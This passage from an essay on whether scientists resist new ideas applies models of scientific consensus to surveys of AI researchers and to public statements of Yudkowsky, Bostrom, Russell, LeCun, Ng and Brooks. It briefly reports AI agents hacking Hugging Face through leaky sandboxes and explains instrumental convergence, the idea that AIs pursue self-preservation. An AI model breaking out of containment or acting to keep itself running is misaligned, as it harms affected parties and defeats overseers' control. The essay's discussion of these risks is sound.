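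He treats the choice between theories in a similar way. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the two theories are true, adding up to 1. If everyone works on the first theory, the field gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the field divides its effort and one theory overcomes its problems while the other fails to, the field gains a smaller amount, u₂. If p is the chance that the true theory overcomes its problems when enough people work on it, dividing the effort is better when

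p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)·u₁

If p is one half and u₂ is half of u₁, the left side is a quarter of u₁. Dividing the effort is then worthwhile only while the first theory is less than 62.5 per cent likely to be true. This argument supports holdouts while the evidence is fairly balanced, and it weakens as the evidence becomes more one-sided.

Kitcher also separates believing a theory from working on it. A chemist can think phlogiston is probably wrong and still work on it because too few others do. Planck's principle is about belief, so continuing to work on an old theory isn't necessarily resistance. The same reasoning applies to work on unpopular new ideas. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical calculations seemed to show that no force could move continents, but the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing Wegener's theory. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it, even if du Toit's choice was irrational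 on the evidence at the time.

The scientists in Kitcher's model know how likely each method is to succeed and how many people are using it, which real scientists do not. Kitcher replies that real scientists often have a rough sense that too many people are working on one approach, and that his numbers idealise this sense.

### Stubborn scientists and shared mistakes

Medical researchers were wrong about stomach ulcers for a long time, which shows what can happen when too few people are stubborn. Two bacteriologists suggested in 1875 that bacteria cause ulcers, and by 1900 several researchers had seen spiral bacteria in the stomachs of people and animals. Others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly to examine biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. He found no bacteria living there and concluded that the earlier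 sightings were contamination.

Most researchers then dropped the bacterial theory. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979 using a silver stain, and he and Barry Marshall later showed that they are the main cause of ulcers. Marshall drank a solution containing the bacteria to help demonstrate this, and the two won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

Kevin Zollman used this case to introduce a model he published in 2010. He thought the ulcer researchers had each behaved sensibly, since Palmer's study was the best they had. But nearly all of them believed it at once and stopped gathering the evidence that would have exposed the error.

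Zollman's simulated scientists choose repeatedly between two methods, without knowing that one succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the other 49.9 per cent. In each round, each scientist runs 1,000 trials of the method they currently think is better, then sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. A scientist's opinion of a method consists of two numbers, α and β, which work like remembered successes and failures. The expected success rate is α/(α + β). After seeing s successes in n trials, the scientist adds s to α and n − s to β.

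Scientists can get stuck on the worse method even if they interpret every result correctly. Suppose one of them expects method 1 to succeed 25 per cent of the time and method 2 to succeed 75 per cent, when the true rates are 80 and 75 per cent. This scientist uses method 2, gets the expected results and never tries method 1.

Zollman compared groups in which everyone sees everyone's results with rings in which each scientist sees only two neighbours' results. After 10,000 rounds, the rings had agreed on the better method more often. When everyone sees the same unlucky run, they may all drop the better method. In a ring, some scientists don't see the bad results, so they keep using the better method, and their later successes can win the others back.

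Strong starting opinions can have the same effect. Gabriel and O'Connor (2022), in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, compare two scientists who each see three failures. The one who started with α and β both at 2 lowers the expected success rate from 50 to 29 per cent, while the one who started with both at 500 lowers it only to 49.9 per cent. When Zollman allowed starting values as high as 7,000, the fully connected groups became the most reliable, because an unlucky run did not change anyone's opinion much.

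The stubborn rings did worse than before. Their members needed a lot of evidence to change their minds and saw very little, so many rings were still divided after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a field needs "transient diversity", meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for each theory to be tested fairly and then ends.

The stubborn scientists in this model respond to new evidence by the same rule as everyone else, so they are not entrenched in that sense. Their starting numbers determine how far they change their views. But Zollman assigned those numbers at random, so nothing justified their initial confidence.

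### How well the results hold up

Zollman's claim about limited communication was too broad. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with different settings, mostly using an earlier and simpler version of the model. With ten scientists doing 1,000 trials a round, the rings' advantage was below 2 percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent.

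Larger groups also had less to gain from limiting communication. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original near-tie between the methods, fully connected groups found the better method 99.12 per cent of the time, in 20 rounds on average. Rings always found it, but took 1,977 rounds on average.

Limited communication therefore helps only when the question is hard, with few researchers, little data and theories that are difficult to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it is odd to restrict data sharing under those conditions. They prefer that scientists keep investigating both theories, or that fields adopt stricter rules about how much evidence they need before settling a question. Transient diversity itself was still beneficial in all the models they discussed.

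*Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compares five ways of preventing early agreement on a bad theory, including strong starting opinions, and finds that greater accuracy often requires far more resources. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) reports simulations based on records of real contacts between people. The simulated community could reach the right answer, but the results depended on the simulation's settings.

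Gabriel and O'Connor asked whether bias could help too. In their model, scientists may ignore results that seem unlikely to them, and accept a result with probability

λ^t

where λ is how probable the result seemed beforehand and t is how intolerant the scientist is. If a result seemed 10 per cent likely, a scientist with t = 0.5 accepts it about 32 per cent of the time, and one with t = 2 accepts it 1 per cent of the time. Moderately biased groups often found the better option more reliably than unbiased ones, because they went on testing both for longer. Under a stronger form of bias, people completely ignored theories they didn't favour, and groups could split permanently.

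Unlike Zollman's stubborn scientists, these scientists are entrenched. They discard evidence because it contradicts their views. Their group can still benefit, so a holdout's usefulness to a field is weak evidence of how well the holdout is reasoning.

Agreement can also be weaker evidence than it looks. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes people who privately draw three marbles each from a bag of reds and blues, then announce in turn which colour they think is more common. Suppose you are fourth and draw two blues and a red, but the three people before you all said red. The first must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out your draw, and the other two announcements add a little more evidence for red. So you say red, and so does everyone after you.

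When people announce their conclusions in turn, the whole group can be wrong even though nobody has reasoned badly, because nearly all the announcements repeat the first few. In experiments where each person makes a private draw, some people ignore the earlier announcements and announce what they drew, which gives those after them new information. Similarly, a scientist who is unimpressed by how many colleagues have accepted a theory may have a point if most of them accepted it because others had.

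### A model of revolutions without holdouts

Fields can also stay with old ideas for long periods without anyone being stubborn. Bramoullé and Saint-Paul (2007), in *Research Cycles*, a working paper that came out in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2010, model researchers who divide their time between improving existing fields and inventing new ones. The value of a paper to its author is

v = ω − β(ln nₜ − ln n̄) + θ(ln nₜ₊₁ − ln nₜ)

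Here ω is the field's potential, nₜ is the number of papers in it at time t, and n̄ is the number it started with. The second term lowers the value of a paper as the field fills up, at a rate set by β. The third term is the credit from later papers that cite the paper, and θ sets how much that credit matters.

Newly invented fields attract researchers, who then have less time to invent anything. If credit from citations is left out (θ = 0), the number of new fields, μ, follows

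μₜ = γ(υ − μₜ₋₁I)

where υ is the total research time, I is the time that each new field attracts in the next period, and γ is the number of new fields that a unit of time produces. When γI is greater than 1, each wave of invention attracts more time than it took to produce, and the swings grow. With υ = 1, γ = 0.7 and γI = 1.5, a starting value of 0.30 is followed by 0.25, 0.33, 0.21, 0.38, 0.13 and 0.51. The next value would be negative, which means that nobody is inventing anything.

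Research then enters something like Kuhn's normal science, which lasts until the old fields are so crowded that researchers gain more by inventing a new one. These cycles are less likely when researchers care about citations, because inventors get credit from everyone who follows them. But if researchers care enough about citations, fads can arise, in which they crowd into new fields because they expect others to follow.

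Bramoullé and Saint-Paul's model explains Kuhn's alternation between quiet periods and upheavals through ordinary incentives. It isn't evidence for or against Planck's principle, because its researchers work for one period and then only enjoy their reputation, so every change of direction has to come from a new cohort. The model also assumes that old fields close once new ones open, so nobody can defend an old theory against a new one.

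### Two scientists who see the same evidence

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far new evidence should move one person. It is simplest with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one scientist starts with odds of 1 to 99 on a new theory, a probability of 1 per cent, and another starts with odds of 1 to 3, or 25 per cent. Both then learn of three independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 5.

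| Findings so far | Doubtful scientist | Receptive scientist | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 25% | 24 |
| One | 5% | 63% | 58 |
| Two | 20% | 89% | 69 |
| Three | 56% | 98% | 42 |

Both scientists multiplied their odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, exactly as the evidence required. Yet after three findings, the doubtful one is barely persuaded, while the receptive one is nearly certain. Their views even move further apart over the first two findings, which an onlooker could easily mistake for both of them hardening their positions.

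If one such finding appears every five years, the receptive scientist passes 50 per cent after five years and the doubtful one after fifteen. A doubtful scientist who retired in year twelve would leave the field unconvinced without having made a mistake. A historian would see newcomers accept the theory and a holdout leave with the old view, as Planck described, so slow agreement isn't enough to show entrenchment.

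Hallgren and colleagues simulated a similar delay. Their sixteen artificial chemists first make observations that fit the phlogiston theory. After 80 rounds the observations change to fit the oxygen theory, because burnt solids now gain weight instead of losing it. The chemists go through a period of uncertainty before they switch, since the new observations first have to outweigh all the earlier ones. In another simulation, half the chemists measure how much gas burning takes up and half measure the change in weight. The two groups come to favour different theories even though they exchange predictions. They both favour oxygen only when they also share how strongly they support each theory.

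Correct updating doesn't make an opinion reasonable if the starting point was unreasonable. A scientist who begins at one in a million needs nine such findings to pass 50 per cent, and one who begins at zero will stay at zero. The doubtful scientist's 1 per cent might come from pride or from watching many bold proposals fail.

Scientists can also dispute the likelihood ratios. If the three findings all came from one faulty instrument, they might deserve little more weight than a single finding, and the doubtful scientist's probability should still be near 5 per cent.

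### Three checks for entrenchment

Three checks can help distinguish a strong starting opinion from entrenchment, both in geologists of the 1960s and in veterans of the AI risk dispute, though all three can mislead.

One test is whether people change their view as much as the evidence they accept implies. If the doubtful scientist agrees that the findings are independent and that each has a likelihood ratio of 5, that scientist's probability should be about 56 per cent. Staying at 5 per cent would need some other explanation. Planck did well by this test in 1900, when he accepted the Berlin measurements and gave up Wien's law as a general formula.

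A determined holdout can pass this check by treating each finding as weak evidence. Someone who gives each finding a likelihood ratio of 1.1 should end up at only 1.3 per cent, so keeping their old view looks consistent. An honest person may also seem to fail, perhaps because they know of an unpublished experiment that pointed the other way. Few scientists publish probabilities, so an observer usually has to guess where they started.

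It also helps to know whether people said beforehand what would change their minds. Those who name a test in advance can't easily dismiss it afterwards as unimportant. But they can name a test so demanding that nobody could carry it out, and even a test chosen sincerely can mislead. A researcher who had promised in 1950 to give up the bacterial theory of ulcers if a large biopsy study found no bacteria would have wrongly abandoned it in 1954, when such a study found none.

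People also can't foresee every kind of evidence. Most geologists came to accept that continents move largely because of results from the ocean floor, which hardly anyone could have named as a test in the 1920s. So a scientist who named no test in advance, or changed their mind for a reason they had never mentioned, may still have been open to persuasion.

The remaining check is whether people judge evidence for and against their views by the same standard. Gabriel and O'Connor cite two studies, from 1993 and 2010, which found that scientists rate research more highly when it confirms what they already believe. Some of this apparent bias may be reasonable. Suppose a laboratory gets the right answer 80 per cent of the time, and a reader thinks a claim has only a 5 per cent chance of being true. If the laboratory reports that the claim is true, the reader should think there is an 83 per cent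 chance that the report is wrong. If it reports that the claim is false, that chance is about 1 per cent.

Each report has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of its own conclusion, so both should shift the reader's odds by the same factor. A reader who decides that the unwelcome report is probably wrong, and reduces its likelihood ratio for that reason, mistakenly counts the starting opinion twice. A fairer test would ask scientists to judge the methods before they see the results.

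A reader who judges both sides by the same standards will find more fault with one side's studies if they really are worse. But a reader who dismisses every study, whether it supports or contradicts their view, also treats both sides alike and learns nothing from the evidence.

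## Surveys of AI researchers on risk, experience and exposure

Several groups have asked AI researchers to estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and many have done so. If concern about such a catastrophe counts as the new idea, Planck's principle suggests that long-serving researchers will give lower estimates than newcomers. The best survey found almost no difference, but few of its respondents had been in the field for long.

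### The 2023 survey of conference authors

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2024, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a journal version under the same title in October 2025. The team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 people (15 per cent) answered. The invitation gave the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on risk.

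All respondents were asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also answered one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

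| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, if machines outdo people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

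The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. People asked the question in the third row, about extinction through losing control of AI, gave higher figures than people asked about extinction from AI in general. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the general one. Naming a cause probably made the event easier to imagine. The 5 per cent median is therefore a rough indication of opinion, and small differences between surveys with different wording mean little.

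### Seniority

Grace and colleagues report that seniority had little effect on the chance respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes. They also divided the sample into quarters by time in the field and by number of citations, and neither made a significant difference to when respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task.

The groups in those two comparisons are small, with 36 to 65 people in each quarter and about 200 in each comparison. The comparisons would probably have revealed an effect that explained a tenth of the variation in opinion, a larger share than Hull, Tessner and Diamond found for Darwin's theory, but could easily have missed one that explained 2 per cent.

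The sample also has few veterans. Half the respondents had spent five years or less in the area of AI they had worked in longest, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were less likely than others to reply. Because respondents were largely in their first decade of research, the survey provides little evidence about senior scientists like those who led the early acceptance of moving continents in Messeri's study.

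The survey is better evidence than that study in one respect. The study relied on publications, whereas the survey's answers were anonymous and carried no professional risk, so young researchers had less reason to hide an unpopular view.

Where respondents had studied mattered more than how long they had worked. Grace and colleagues found that those who took their first degree in Asia gave a median probability of 10 per cent for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5 per cent for those who took it in Europe or North America.

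Grace ran another round in 2024, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists the results as "coming soon". Early in 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI forecasting from the research organisation RAND, still treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey of its kind.

### Thinking about the question

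Answers differed more by exposure to the subject than by seniority. Respondents rated how much thought they had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, from "very little" to "a great deal". Those who chose one of the top two answers gave extinction or disempowerment a median chance of 9 per cent, and those who chose one of the bottom two gave it 5 per cent. On the question about the five outcomes, both groups gave extremely bad ones a median chance of 5 per cent.

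The gap is modest even if learning explains all of it. Everything a person had read and thought would need a combined likelihood ratio of only about 1.9 to move them from a 5 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 19) to 9 per cent (odds of about 1 to 10). But Grace and colleagues warn that the causation may run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject.

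The figures do help answer a different objection, that worried researchers were more likely to take the survey and so raised the result. AI Impacts points out that respondents who had thought little about AI risk gave the same 5 per cent median as the whole sample. Such people are unlikely to have taken the survey because of the subject.

Self-selection can be very strong when people choose to take part because of the topic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event before it began, using an adapted version of the same question. The median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent band. The audience were not mainly AI researchers, and AI had advanced in the two years since the 2023 survey, but much of the tenfold gap between the two results probably comes from who chose to attend.

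### Familiarity with the arguments

Severin Field, a research fellow in Cambridge, looked at exposure in more detail in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He surveyed 111 people, mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference, along with PhD students and some AI safety researchers. About 10 per cent of those he emailed replied. Respondents rated their familiarity with technical terms and their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", but were not asked for probabilities.

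Most respondents to Field's survey (77 per cent) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent thought such risks are overstated. Few knew the safety literature well. For example, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. Respondents who knew the term better tended to agree less that the risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

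That correlation accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion, and a handful of people could have produced it. Field's averages for safety researchers are all exact sevenths, so apparently only seven of them rated the statements. Safety researchers know the terms because of their work, and they rated the "overstated" statement about 1.75 points lower than everyone else on a five-point scale. If familiarity and opinion were unrelated within each group, the correlation across the whole sample would be

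r = p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂ / (s₁ × s₂)

where p is the safety researchers' share of the sample, d₁ and d₂ are the gaps between the groups in familiarity and in opinion, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two ratings. Suppose that p is 0.08 and that safety researchers rated their familiarity 2.5 points higher. With standard deviations of 1.3 for familiarity, which is an estimate, and 1.19 for opinion, r is −0.21. So the seven safety researchers could account for nearly the whole correlation, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

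Each side of the AI risk dispute can use these surveys to argue that the other is uninformed. In the 2023 survey, 55 per cent of the 671 people who were asked thought that concerns about future risks from AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Field found that the most concerned people in his sample knew slightly less about machine learning, and the least concerned knew less about safety.

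Field asked about years of professional experience, and the academics had a median of about five. He reports no breakdown of views by experience.

### Asking about worries instead of probabilities

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London object to asking for probabilities at all. They argue that such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hide how varied and uncertain their views are, and leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that the group behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk.

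In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 authors of recent AI preprints to take their own survey, and analysed 4,260 responses. They give the response rate as 7.6 per cent, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. AI Impacts puts it at 4 per cent, which matches the number of responses analysed.

The researchers' main question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered in their own words. The researchers then sorted the answers into categories.

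| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable, 5 per cent worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not think it inevitable. The paper also compares men with women and universities with companies, but reports no breakdown by age or years in the field.

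O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4 per cent as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in public debate. The figure doesn't conflict with the 2023 survey, because a researcher who thinks extinction has a 5 per cent chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. In the 2023 survey, 86 per cent of those asked thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any of the other ten scenarios. Some of the answers about alignment, control or misuse could also involve catastrophes.

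Their objection to probabilities is partly right, since wording affects the answers. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant one in a million would probably enter 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. It also argues that governments have to act on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down.

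For testing Planck's principle, asking researchers for probabilities has an advantage over asking for their main worry, even if the probabilities are inaccurate. If a researcher's answer to the same question rises from 1 per cent to 10, their view has changed, and any bias in the wording affects both answers. Asking for their main worry would not reveal the change if they named misinformation both times.

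### Leaders of the risk community and professional forecasters

In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed the attendees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related work. They published the answers of the 59 who consented. They asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, and the lowest matched the median answer from conference authors in 2023.

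The question doesn't mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war, engineered diseases and anything else that might end or disempower humanity. Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" means. The published results group respondents by when they expect artificial general intelligence, and those who expect it sooner gave slightly higher risk estimates. The published results include no breakdown by age or years in the field.

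People who have spent their careers on catastrophic risk have as much invested in their view as veteran sceptics have in theirs. People who thought the risk tiny would have had little reason to take up the work, so a high median estimate at their own summit doesn't show that they are entrenched, and it gives little independent support for the risk being high.

A forecasting tournament in 2022 asked several kinds of expert how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. According to Grace and colleagues, the median was 3 per cent among AI experts, 4.75 per cent among 15 specialists in existential risk, and 0.38 per cent among 88 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. The tournament left out disempowerment, which may explain part of the gap between the AI experts and the 2023 survey. Superforecasters' careers depend less on either view, but their records come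 mostly from questions that resolve within a few years.

Earlier surveys used different groups and questions, so their results cannot be joined into one series. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. In a 2019 survey of 524 conference authors, summarised by Grace and colleagues, the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 2 per cent.

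### What a single survey cannot separate

Even if one of these surveys had found that veterans were less concerned about AI risk than newcomers, it could not have shown why. The two groups entered the field at different times and learned different things. People might become less concerned as their careers go on, or each generation might keep the view it started with.

| Year of starting in the field | Estimate in 2023 | In 2033, if concern falls with career age | In 2033, if each generation keeps its view |
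|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8% | 5% | 8% |
| 2010 | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| 2000 | 2% | – | – |

The two explanations fit the 2023 column equally well, but the field's average would rise as younger researchers replace older ones only if each generation keeps its views.

People leaving the field can create a third pattern. If researchers who become worried stop publishing at the main conferences, perhaps to work on policy, a survey of conference authors will find little worry among veterans, even if many veterans have become worried.

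Repeating a survey with new people each time helps only partly. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent. The 2023 round covered more venues, but authors from the original two venues had much the same opinions as the rest. If newcomers had replaced a fifth of the field in those fourteen months, the share among them would have had to be 50 points lower than among those who left to explain the fall. That is hard to believe, so some people who stayed probably became less worried. The surveys cannot show who they were or how long they had been in the field.

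A steady median can also hide many changes of opinion. The median probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It could have stayed the same whether nobody changed their mind or many people became more worried while as many others became less so.

### Asking the same people again

A better design is a panel survey, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions every year. They would record each person's career age, eminence and specialty at the start. They would need to keep questioning people who leave the field, and should include both AI researchers who are concerned about the risk and those who are sceptical. The survey could then show directly how often people change their minds, and whether veterans' views shift less than newcomers' after the same event.

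A panel could also help separate learning from self-selection. Some members who had thought little about AI risk in the first year would have thought a lot about it by the fifth. If their median estimate was already 9 per cent at the start, worry led them to the subject. If it rose from 5 per cent to 9, thinking about the subject probably changed their minds, especially if the median stayed at 5 among similar people who had not looked into it.

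A panel survey that kept 85 per cent of its members each year would have only 44 per cent left after five years, and those who dropped out might be the ones who had lost interest in the risk. Panel members also age together, so a change they all share could come from age or from events. Comparing how members of different career ages respond to the same event partly avoids this problem.

Field came closest to this design, though over minutes instead of years. He gave each person one of four short texts and asked for their opinions before and after reading it. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. The texts were assigned at random, so worried people could not choose the warnings. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance.

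Field suggests that people may be defensive about their views. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so the study could have missed a modest effect. A few minutes' reading may also justify only a small change of mind, especially for someone who already knew the argument. Nobody measured how far the texts should have moved a careful reader, so the result is not evidence of entrenchment.

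The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has set up a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, mentioned in Sarma and colleagues' review. To test Planck's principle with it, researchers would need each member's career age and answers over time. Each round's average would not be enough, since it could stay the same while veterans and newcomers moved in opposite directions.

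## The public records of long-standing figures in the AI risk dispute

A panel survey of AI researchers would take years to produce results, but some people have publicly stated their views on AI risk for a decade or more. Six of them are prominent enough that opponents could accuse them of clinging to old views. The three who are concerned are Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); Nick Bostrom, a philosopher; and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The three sceptics are Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs; Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain; and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

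The dated statements of six famous people show what each expected and how each responded when events turned out differently. They cannot show how often experts change their minds, because these six are famous partly for having held a firm position.

### Three concerned figures

Around 2000, Yudkowsky wanted to build an AI smarter than people as soon as possible, and assumed that it would work out for itself what was right. In 2001 his institute guessed that its own AI would pass human level sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Within a few years he had decided that a machine could be far more intelligent than people and still pursue goals worthless to them. He has argued this ever since, including in his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

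Yudkowsky's latest statement followed the AI-assisted proof in November 2026 of the Riemann hypothesis, until then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him calling the problem "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Yudkowsky says this because the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test, including improving AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent, which is not yet weapons-grade but comes from a process that could get there.

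In a 1998 paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom predicted that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) was less definite about dates and argued that such a system could by default lead to catastrophe because of instrumental convergence, an idea most of Field's respondents barely knew. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) still treats catastrophe as a serious possibility, but argues that even a high risk is often worth taking if we consider only people now alive, who will otherwise die of age or disease. For many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and pause briefly before using it fully, a recommendation Yudkowsky would reject.

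Russell has moved the other way on policy. In 2014 he, Stephen Hawking and two other physicists called for more research, writing that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. In October 2025 Russell signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. His reason throughout has been that a machine pursuing a fixed objective will do harm if the objective leaves out something people care about.

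### Three sceptical figures

In February 2016 LeCun wrote on Facebook that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely and that any risk was decades away. He said robots could take over the world only through "many stupid engineering mistakes and ridiculously bad design", with no regard for safety (post reproduced in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*). He had labelled the post as not entirely serious, but he made the same argument in earnest on Quora that year. City AM's *Phew! Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat* reported that he allowed that a disaster was possible but said people "would have to be very stupid" to let it happen. *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017) reported that he still thought machines were decades from matching human intelligence.

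In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said that the agents had done exactly what they were asked to do and that their sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable" and said he was not worried "at all" about extinction.

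Eleven days later, at an event in Seoul, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He argued that AI improves gradually and in many areas, so no system can suddenly become powerful enough to rule people. He also said that today's AI only replays what humanity already knows, except in mathematics and software development, and this exception is the main visible change in his position.

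Ng said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he publicly asked people to explain how AI could cause extinction, and spoke to some who were worried, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He was not persuaded, and accused large technology companies of promoting the fear to win regulation that would hold back competitors. In January 2026, in his newsletter *The Batch*, he proposed a test for artificial general intelligence, which a system would pass if it could do several days of unfamiliar office work, set by a judge, as well as a skilled person. He hoped the test would reduce exaggerated claims that such systems were about to arrive.

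Brooks set out his early view in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), an essay published on Robohub that November. He thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years", and wrote that with spectacular luck AI would have the intentions of a lizard within thirty years. He argued that deep learning can sort pictures of cats from other pictures without understanding what a cat is, and that it gives a machine no goals. In his view, a dangerous AI would need goals, a direct understanding of the world, hands more skilful than a person's and enough insight into people to outwit them. Brooks (2017) later praised a newspaper article for arguing against the "hysteria" about AI as an existential threat.

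Brooks's reasoning in 2026 is still mostly about speed. In August, he argued in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that technologies take decades of large-scale use to reshape an economy. When a reader suggested that generative AI might be shortening the cycle, he answered that there was no reason to think this time was different.

### Forecasts of capability

Predictions about what AI will be able to do, and when, are the only claims in these records that have been tested so far. Both sides have made some that turned out wrong.

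| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's institute, 2001: its own AI passes human level, probably around 2008 to 2010 | It never built such a system |
| Bostrom, 2014: at the current pace, a program beats the world Go champion in about ten years | A program beat the top-ranked player in 2017 |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: at least a 16% chance that AI can win Mathematical Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | Two AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025 |
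| LeCun, 2022: no language model, however large, will learn from text that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed | Models answered such questions correctly within about a year |
| Brooks, 2018: no laboratory shows a robot that can get around almost any American home before 2026 | Brooks knew of none by July 2026 |

The Olympiad forecast is unusual because two people put numbers on the same event. Yudkowsky made it in a discussion with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who is also concerned about AI risk but expects a more gradual transition. They were forecasting whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the probability at less than 8 per cent. He also calculated in advance that a gold would give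 a likelihood ratio of 16/8, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favour, and that no gold would give one of 92/84, or about 1.1, in his own.

In 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced systems that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky's judgement twice as much on this kind of question. But Yudkowsky had also thought the event unlikely, at odds of about 5 to 1 against, and several people commenting on the bet had given it a higher chance. Christiano was right about a second forecast, which gave AI only a 4 per cent chance of solving the contest's hardest problem. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal is weak evidence of progress, since the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. Christiano had warned that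 one of the four contests AI could try was likely to be easy.

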